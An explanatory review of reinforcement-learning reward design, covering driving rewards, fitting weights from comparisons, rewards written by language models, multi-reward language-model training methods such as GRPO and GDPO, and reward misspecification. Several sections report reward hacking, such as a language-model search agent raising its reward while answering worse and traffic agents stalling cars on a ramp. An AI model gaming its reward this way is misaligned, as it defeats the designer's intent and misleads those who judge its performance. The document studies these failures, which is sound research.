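One way to check a reward function is to compare its preference ordering with people's. The designer picks two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues used a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. A reward function that gives the crash a higher return is faulty.

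A reward can pass this check and still penalize crashes too little. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision. A parked car gets 0. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres also gets 0, because the penalty cancels the 100 points it earns for distance. An agent trained on this reward would favour driving over staying parked as long as it crashes less often than once per 100 kilometres.

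Knox and colleagues calculate this indifference point from three outcomes of a trip:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Here G is the return and p is the chance of arriving at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. On a 10-kilometre trip, arriving earns 10 points and crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. Setting the right-hand side to 0 gives p = 95/105, or about 0.905. The distance per collision is then

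(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100 kilometres

The 0.5 accounts for the half-trip that ends in the crash. Other terms can change the result a lot. With an extra 50 points for arriving, the agent would accept a crash every 21 kilometres, even though the collision penalty is still 100.

The results of all eight checks were as follows:

| Check | Sign of a problem | Driving papers |
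|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference ordering | A clearly worse drive gets a higher return | 7 of 9 favoured the crash over staying parked |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A trained agent earns reward through unwanted behaviour | No catastrophic case, one subtle one |
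| Missing terms | An outcome people care about has no term | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to help the agent perform | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with the crash rates of three groups of American drivers: 50- to 60-year-olds, who have the fewest police-reported collisions per kilometre; 16- to 17-year-olds, who have the most; and drunk 16- to 17-year-olds, whose risk they estimated at 37 times that of sober drivers the same age. At the indifference point of the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car would crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and 74,000 times as often as the sober ones.

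The comparison is rough because one of the nine papers was about a racing game, the human figures leave out collisions that nobody reported to the police, and the calculation ignores the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. These flaws are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

A large collision penalty can also stop an agent from learning to drive, because an unskilled agent does best by staying parked. Knox and colleagues propose starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The snowflake experiment on TCV gives some support for the second approach, since its narrow tolerance worked only after the agent had learned the basic task.

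A sensible indifference point for a parked car doesn't cover every situation. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent stuck behind an obstacle may get a higher total reward by crashing than by waiting. As in the motor example, one large penalty for ending the episode can be smaller than the sum of many small ones for continuing. Many of the rewards they reviewed also give all collisions the same penalty, so an agent loses no more reward for hitting a pedestrian at high speed than for a scrape in a car park.

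Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a reward counted only deaths, at that value, and travel, at one dollar per kilometre, travel would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometres. But some outcomes, such as frightening a passenger, have no agreed price.

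### Fitting the weights to comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to name a weight. Shi and Knox's framework, published in August 2026, uses such choices to find the weights. The designer first lists the basic objectives and replaces each with measurable outcomes, such as a trip's length in seconds and its cost in dollars.

Shi and Knox then remove outcomes that would count the same thing twice. The designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others, and rates how hard each is to measure. An outcome can be left out if each of its direct causes is either in the reward or covered by its own causes in the same way. An algorithm finds the set with the least total measurement difficulty that covers every outcome the designer wants to include. However, this can replace a result with its causes. For example, the reward could favor low speed and large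 gaps between cars instead of penalizing collisions, which changes the objective and comes close to the shaping that Knox and colleagues warn against.

To find the weights, the method starts with all the combinations that are still possible and asks questions that rule some of them out. Suppose the reward has two terms, minutes saved with weight w₁ and dollars saved with weight w₂, and both weights lie between 0 and 1. The possible combinations fill a square. The designer is asked to choose between a trip that saves 10 minutes and one that saves 10 dollars, and chooses the money. This means that

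10w₂ ≥ 10w₁, or w₂ ≥ w₁

The line w₂ = w₁ runs diagonally across the square, and the answer eliminates the half below it. Each further question cuts what remains:

| Choice | Answer | Value of a minute | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes or $10 | Money | Up to $1.00 | 1/2 |
| 20 minutes or $10 | Time | $0.50 to $1.00 | 1/4 |
| 40 minutes or $30 | Money | $0.50 to $0.75 | 1/8 |

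Ten answers would narrow the value of a minute to within a fifth of a cent. With more terms, the region has more dimensions, and Shi and Knox use existing algorithms to choose cuts near its centre. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms times the logarithm of the precision required.

The paper offers proofs but no experiment or user trial, so nobody knows how well people would answer. The method guarantees that the answers never contradict each other, which also makes mistakes hard to notice. If a minute is really worth $1.20 to the designer but the first answer is a mistake, the later answers can only bring the estimate close to $1.00. A run of answers that all point towards the same edge would be a warning sign, and repeating an early question would be a simple safeguard.

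The comparisons also describe each trip only by the outcomes on the list. If the list leaves out noise, the comparisons won't cover it, and the fitted weights will be precise but won't account for it. A poor measure of an outcome causes a similar problem. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but a heavy car that hits a pedestrian may slow down less sharply than one that brakes hard to avoid him.

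### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the whole reward function, including its terms and weights. Eureka, introduced by Ma and colleagues in 2023, was an early system of this kind. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains a policy on each one. The system keeps the best reward function and sends statistics on each of its terms to the language model, so that the model can write improved versions.

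Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that success rates don't show how an agent succeeds. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package instead, which can give the same success rate as pushing it.

The RDA system splits the instruction into subtasks, and a model that can interpret video scores each subtask from 0 to 1. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises its code to fix the faults seen in the video. At one stage the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact for whichever hand touched it less. This factor works as a gate, so the humanoid gets little reward for moving the package unless both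 hands touch it.

Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. The success rate comes from the simulator. For the alignment score, a language model rated how well videos of the trained robots matched the instruction, and these ratings were rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: alignment | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: alignment |
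|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The figures for people's rewards on the humanoid tasks come from the paper's chart, but its text gives 0.08 and 0.25. Either way, RDA followed the instructions more closely than Eureka but completed fewer humanoid tasks. On two representative tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so video analysis accounts for most of the improvement.

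RDA uses GPT-5 to select rewards, and GPT-4.1, also an OpenAI model, supplies the alignment scores. The two models may miss the same problems, and the study has no human ratings to check them against. The search also takes a lot of compute, since five rounds of eight candidates require 40 training runs for one humanoid task.

A language model may add a requirement that the designer forgot. In an example from the paper, RDA revised a subtask so that the robot had to push the package "gently", a word that wasn't in the original instruction. That is useful if the package is fragile, but the model could equally add a requirement that the designer doesn't want, so someone still has to read the revised subtasks.

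### Tests instead of weights

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) replaces hand-set weights with tests of a whole run. A pass-fail test checks whether the run meets a requirement, such as keeping a walking robot's torso above a certain height. An indicative test gives a number, such as the torso's average height, which helps the agent improve before it can pass.

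The method compares pairs of runs and ranks the one that passes more tests higher. If both pass the same number, it compares them on the hardest tests, then on the indicative results. Two runs that pass every test count as equal. A neural network learns a return that agrees with these comparisons, and a second network divides that return into rewards for single steps.

On simulated robots, this method matched or outperformed the benchmark's handwritten rewards with one learning algorithm, although it learned more slowly at first. With another algorithm, it did much worse on some tasks. In one running task, the agent trained on the handwritten reward kept its body upright but too low, while the test-driven agent kept its body upright and high enough, and ran equally fast. The test-driven agent's posture and speed were less steady during the run, perhaps because the tests measured only the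 run as a whole.

As with constraints, the designer has to choose thresholds instead of weights. Counting the tests passed can still produce a bad ranking. Suppose a car has three tests: no collision, at least 5 kilometres covered, and an average speed above 30 kilometres an hour. A car that crashes after 5 kilometres can pass two, while a parked car passes only one, so the method would rank the crash higher. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in seven driving rewards.

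Yu and colleagues built their tests from the same quantities as the benchmark's own rewards. Their experiments therefore show that the method can balance known requirements, but did not test whether it can find unknown ones.

### Finding a term nobody thought of

Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine driving papers whose rewards have no term for comfort. The calculations above might not reveal this omission. Suppose a designer uses the reward of 1 point per kilometre and −100 per collision to rank a smooth trip, a parked car and a crash. The reward ranks them correctly. The fault appears only if the designer adds a trip with constant hard braking, which gets the same return as the smooth one.

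A designer can measure this agreement over many runs by asking people to rank them and counting the pairs that the reward puts in the same order. With the jerky trip included, the reward's order matches people's on five of the six pairs, and the two trips in the sixth get equal rewards. But the count depends on which runs people see. If all of them are smooth, the two rankings can match perfectly even though the reward leaves out comfort.

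Trained agents are a good source of such runs, because they often do things no designer would have thought to include. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for this purpose. They accept changing the true reward when an agent's behaviour has shown the designer what the task requires, but object to changing it to make the agent learn better. They would also let designers tune shaping terms freely, provided these are separate from the true reward.

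The people who judge the runs need to see more than the quantities already in the reward. A passenger will notice hard braking that a table of distances and collisions leaves out. Some effects, such as brake wear or delays to the traffic behind, don't show up in a single ride or video.

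## Rewards with several terms in language-model training

In language-model training, most reward terms score a piece of text, whereas the terms of a driving or walking reward mostly measure physical quantities. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward usually arrives only at the end and scores the answer as a whole.

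Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large collection, and often to imitate example answers, so it already writes fluently.

### The terms in use

Early systems used a learned preference score. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to pick the best of several continuations of a text. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices and used its output as the reward. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the same approach to following instructions. Both systems also penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, describe this combination of learned reward and penalty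 as the standard pipeline for learning from human feedback.

A preference score has no target value that marks an answer as good enough. The reward model learns only from comparisons between answers, and adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged.

Later recipes add terms that a program or another language model can check, or use such terms instead of the preference score:

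| Term | How developers compute it | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | A network predicts which answer people would choose | None |
| Correctness | 1 if the final answer matches the reference, or the share of tests that a program passes | 1 |
| Format | 1 if the reasoning and the answer appear between the required markers | 1 |
| Length | 1 if the answer has at most 4,000 tokens | 1 |
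| Language consistency | Share of the words in the reasoning that are in the intended language | 1 |
| Safety rules | Weighted checks, such as whether a refusal sounds judgemental | Depends on the weights |
| Rubric items | Weighted share of listed criteria that the answer meets, according to another language model | 1 |

The correctness, format and length checks come from NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek described the language term in its 2025 report on the R1 model, whose reasoning had tended to mix languages. The term made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) adds its safety checks to a preference score, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

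*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines seven reward terms to train models that write programs. The weights are 0.05 each for the right format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference program, and 0.20 for speed. The speed term counts only if the program passes every test. A program that passes every test always outranks one that doesn't, because it scores at least 0.95, even if it breaks the format rule and looks nothing like the reference, while a program that fails a test scores at most 0.70.

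### The KL penalty

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is called the KL penalty, after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. Like the terms in a control reward, it measures deviation from a target, but here the target is a whole set of probabilities. For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that a reference model, usually the starting model, produces answer y. Let π(y) be the probability under the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

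KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training maximises

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL

where r(y) is the total of all the other terms for answer y, and β (beta) is the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives

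r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Substituting this into J makes the reference probabilities cancel and leaves

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second part is the divergence between π and π*, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives A with a probability of 80 per cent and B with 20 per cent, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the formula multiplies B's probability by e, or 2.718, and leaves A's unchanged. This gives 0.8 and 0.544, which become 60 and 40 per cent after dividing by their sum. Other values of β give these results:

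| β | Probability of B | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling the weights of all the other terms has the same effect as halving β. For small departures from the reference, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probability. The penalty for the first small changes is therefore very small, and even a slight difference in reward shifts the probabilities a little.

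A rare answer can become common despite the penalty. If the reference model gave B once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy with β = 0.1 would give it 69 per cent of the time. But an answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, raising β when the divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low. The multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning works in much the same way. Developers have to choose the target divergence by judgement, because no user wants a particular divergence. Some newer recipes treat the penalty as optional. For example, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses its training method without the penalty.

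### Comparing answers within a group

Many recent recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group mean replaces the separate network that older methods train to predict future reward. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

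The usual practice with several rewards is to add them up, then calculate the advantages from the totals. Liu and colleagues point out that this discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by n − 1), so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 double both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. An answer that beats the other on both counts therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single count.

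The NVIDIA researchers' alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Advantages of 0.71 and 1.41 still differ after rescaling.

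GDPO loses other distinctions. In one of the paper's tasks, where models learn to call software tools, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1. Suppose one answer has the right format and a correctness score of 1, and the other has the wrong format and a correctness score of 3. The totals are 2 and 3, so GRPO favours the second answer. With GDPO they tie, because each is better on one reward and the size of the gap doesn't count. Separate normalisation gives each reward a similar spread whatever its original scale, so it changes the effective weights as well as preserving information. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

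On this task, Liu and colleagues averaged the results of five training runs for each method. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 30.2 per cent under GRPO and 32.8 per cent under GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 76.3 and 80.7 per cent respectively. They also tested a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct. Its accuracy was 29.3 per cent, and none of its answers had the right format. The correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward because its range was wider.

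GDPO's largest reported gain over GRPO is 6.3 percentage points on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, where GDPO lowered accuracy less than GRPO did. The researchers rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 per cent before this training, 29.4 per cent after training with GDPO and 23.1 per cent after training with GRPO. GDPO also cut the share of answers over the limit from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent. All three models in the experiment scored lower on AIME after training with either method, but they improved on some easier tests.

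GDPO's advantage over GRPO mostly disappeared in one experiment. When Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes on their seven-term programming reward, the two methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points better at the largest.

### Correlation, saturation and changing weights

Rewards that tend to rise and fall together make the total vary more, which increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Hu and colleagues show that GRPO therefore takes smaller steps when rewards are positively correlated and larger ones when they conflict. However, a reward with a large range can dominate this adjustment. In their example with three rewards, one has a variance of 14.2 and accounts for 91 per cent of the total variance, although it is only weakly correlated with the others.

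CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total but divides it by a quantity based only on the correlations. This changes the size of the update but not the ranking of answers to a question. On average over four programming tests, the share of problems solved at the first attempt was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO. For the largest model, the share solved on the main test rose from 15.8 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of programs that ran without errors fell from 85.5 to 80.7 per cent.

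Wang and colleagues address a different weakness. A model may soon earn nearly all the available format reward, but a fixed weight keeps pushing it towards better format. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and multiplies its weight by

(1 − s)^c

where s is the average reward in the current batch, as a fraction of the available range, and c sets the strength of the effect. Suppose format has reached 0.95 and correctness 0.40. With c = 0.75, the multipliers are 0.11 for format and 0.68 for correctness, so correctness now counts about six times as much relative to format as the original weights imply.

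The change can mean that training discourages an answer it would otherwise encourage. With equal weights, training encourages an answer whose advantage for format is twice as large as its disadvantage for correctness. In this example, the combined advantage becomes negative once c exceeds ln 2/ln 12, or 0.28, where 12 is the ratio of the room left for improvement in correctness (0.60) to that in format (0.05).

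SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, but it exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15. Each configuration was trained only once. A separate experiment, with two or three runs per method, also included other ways of changing the weights. SAW and DVAO set weights according to how much each reward varies, GD²PO reduces conflicts between rewards, and Focal Reward, which the researchers adapted to this task, measures saturation for rubric items.

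| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| GD²PO | 39.5 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0 | 508 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9 | 856 |

Every method made the answers much shorter, but only SA-MRPO made the model more accurate than it was before training. Its lead over SAW is 2.5 points, and the standard deviations between runs are about 2 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. GRPO is more clearly worse, since its answers were about as long as theirs but far less accurate.

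A low average reward doesn't always mean that improvement is possible. If a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem still earns only about 80 per cent of the correctness reward, and SA-MRPO would keep giving that reward extra weight. SA-MRPO also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it has already learned. The weight on the format reward, for example, rises again only after the model's format has worsened and the average has fallen.

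### When the easy reward wins

Changing the weights can have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rewards for correctness and length, keeping the correctness weight at 1 and trying length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25.

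Length is much easier to learn than correctness. In the training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the length weight. On a hard question, all the answers may be wrong, so only the length reward differs. If two of four answers are short enough, the totals are w, w, 0 and 0, where w is the length weight. The distances from the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to w, so the advantages don't depend on it. On such a question, a length weight of 0.01 pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. GDPO avoids this cancellation by applying the weights after normalising each reward, but its final rescaling can restore part of the strength that a small weight removes.

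The researchers then added a hard gate, which paid the length reward only for correct answers. The AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Answers over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7 | 12.3 |

When every answer to a question is wrong, the gate leaves all the rewards at zero, so training on that question no longer pushes the model towards short answers. After GDPO training with the gated reward, the model was more accurate than before and gave far fewer long answers. The weight also became a usable control, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

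### When emphasis backfires

Rombach and colleagues tested whether reward weights could steer models that turn a written description of a business process into a diagram. Automated checks scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on whether it followed the rules of the notation, was simple enough to read, and matched a reference diagram. One reward weighted these three qualities equally. Three others gave 60 per cent of the weight to one quality and 20 per cent to each of the other two. An invalid diagram received −1.

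The researchers trained two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, which had first learned from example diagrams. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with the probability of a whole answer instead of individual tokens. This table shows the score for each quality under equal weights and when that quality had 60 per cent of the weight:

| Quality | Llama, equal | Llama, emphasised | Qwen, equal | Qwen, emphasised |
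|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Easy to read | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Matches the reference | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

Giving a quality extra weight improved it in only one of six cases. That case was readability for Qwen, whose diagrams also followed the rules less well. These scores cover only valid diagrams. When the reward emphasised the match with the reference, Llama produced 38 valid diagrams from 105 descriptions, compared with 102 under equal weights.

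The Llama model trained on the reward that emphasises rules scores 0.68 under that reward, on average, for its valid diagrams. The model trained with equal weights would score 0.86 under the same reward. Training therefore failed to find a policy that was better by the stated priorities. Rombach and colleagues suggest that a dominant term gives the algorithm too little basis for distinguishing between the four diagrams in each group.

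Removing the penalty for invalid diagrams caused a similar failure in Qwen. With equal weights and no penalty, it learned to produce almost the same simple structure for every description. These diagrams scored 0.964 for readability but only 0.750 for following the rules. The paper compares this to reward hacking, but the repeated structure did poorly even on the reward used to train it. The three qualities averaged 0.75, compared with 0.79 when training included the penalty.

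Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as a default. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because some of the variation in scores doesn't come from the weights. They trained models on two separately programmed versions of the equal-weight reward that are mathematically identical. Llama's score for following the rules was 0.869 with one version and 0.926 with the other when it had first learned from example diagrams, and 0.839 and 0.664 when it had not. Without that earlier training, Llama also did better on all three qualities when the reward emphasised the match with the reference than it did with the second equal-weight version. The paper's significance tests cover differences between test descriptions, not between repeated training runs. The results show that giving a term more weight may fail to improve it, but they don't establish that equal weights are best.

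### A search agent that answered worse

In a plain sum, a model can also raise its reward while getting worse at the main task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes such a case in a model with 4 billion parameters that searches a text collection before answering questions. Its reward added five terms:

- the overlap between its answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1
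- a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for badly formed search commands

The model could do well on the last four terms without answering correctly. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, and about 88 per cent of answers drew on the retrieved text. But on held-out questions, exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference) had fallen from about 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the answers became so long that the system cut them off. Verma doubled the maximum length, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

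He concludes that the structure of the reward caused the problem and that changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. The second collapse is evidence against the length limit as the cause, but none of the ablations he lists (runs with one part removed or changed) tries other weights in the plain sum.

To fix this, Verma put the four behaviour terms behind a smooth gate on correctness, and he reports that the reward hacking stopped. He prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO uses only the reward's value, not its derivative. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing about how to search.

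The ablations support a more modest claim for the gate, because a run with the plain sum did not collapse when Verma also used Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps a model's outputs from becoming too uniform. Its results were still worse than with the gate. A run rewarded only for correctness collapsed after making far too many searches, so the behaviour terms were useful. The tests of individual terms are incomplete. The run without the retrieval bonus ran out of memory, Verma paused the one without the search penalty, and the one without the repetition penalty had not started.

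This work was done by one practitioner, often with a single training run per setting, and its measurements are uncertain. Two evaluations of his best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and he has not found out why they differ. The gap is slightly larger than the fall in exact match he attributes to reward hacking.

Verma also tried normalising the five rewards separately. He calls this method GDPO, but says it is his own variant, not NVIDIA's. None of its four versions did better than the gated sum. One was unstable, one ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and one had learned nothing after about 250. He gives two reasons. First, the rewards in his task are correlated, because a good search tends to improve both the answer and its support in the retrieved text, and he believes that normalising them separately then produces conflicting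 updates. Second, the gate already prioritised correctness, which left little for the new method to fix.

Correlation between the rewards is unlikely to explain the failure by itself. In Liu and colleagues' programming experiment, the rewards for passing tests and for running without errors were also related, yet GDPO matched GRPO's pass rates and produced fewer faulty programs. In notes on two of the failed versions, Verma mentions a diluted signal. If the five rewards have equal weights after normalisation, the model can again gain more from the other four combined than from correctness.

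## How a reward comes to be misspecified

Verma traced his search agent's reward hacking to how he had combined the terms. The terms themselves can also cause reward hacking, and a reward that works with a weak agent can fail when a stronger one optimises it.

### Four faults

A designer can leave out a term, give it the wrong weight, choose a poor measure for it, or apply it too narrowly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied deliberately faulty rewards, and their tasks provide an example of each:

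- **Missing term:** an agent sets social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. Its reward covers public health and the economy but not the political cost of the rules.
- **Wrong weight:** a traffic reward covers journey times and acceleration, but penalizes acceleration too little, so the cars emit more carbon than the designer wants.
- **Poor measure:** the designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed.
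- **Narrow range:** a city measures speeds only on its highways, and the agent pushes the congestion onto local streets. A heating reward that covers only office hours has the same fault in time, because it ignores the people who clean the building at night.

Pan and colleagues use three categories, because they count a missing term as a kind of poor measure. Mathematically, a missing term is a term with a weight of zero, but it is harder to correct than a wrong weight. A designer who suspects a weight is wrong can change it and retrain, but a missing term may involve a quantity that nobody is measuring.

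### The boat race

The best-known poor measure is the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players understand the goal as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016), the company's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Their agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

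DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, like the progress bonus that kept Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circling. However, the points were the game's own score, not a bonus added to help training. They presumably work well enough for human players, who want to finish the race anyway.

### Stronger agents, worse results

The boat race is a single case, but Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, the video game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a true reward. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

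| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
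| Epidemic | No term for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five faults. Nine hand-made proxies are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer. But an underweighted term, unlike a missing one, still gives the agent some incentive to do what the designer wants.

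The clearest failure was on a road where cars from a ramp merged onto a highway. The agent controlled some of the cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

Holding one car on the ramp can raise the average speed of all the cars while lengthening their average journey time. Suppose 20 cars travel 600 metres, and merging slows them all to 12 metres per second. Each journey takes 50 seconds. If one car waits on the ramp for ten minutes and the other 19 drive at 15 metres per second, the average speed during the wait is 14.25 metres per second, but the average journey takes more than 68 seconds. Waiting longer adds to the car's journey time but doesn't lower the average speed any further,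 because the car has already stopped.

In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant imposing rules when the public saw few signs of infection, which the true reward penalized as politically damaging. Some governments would accept that damage. Researchers also wrote the formula for the true reward, so how an agent is judged depends on their choices.

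The diabetes task depends even more on such a choice. The proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. The paper uses prices of 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved, but a patient with good insurance might still prefer it.

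Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

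Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A larger network had not lowered the true reward with that proxy. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy reward.

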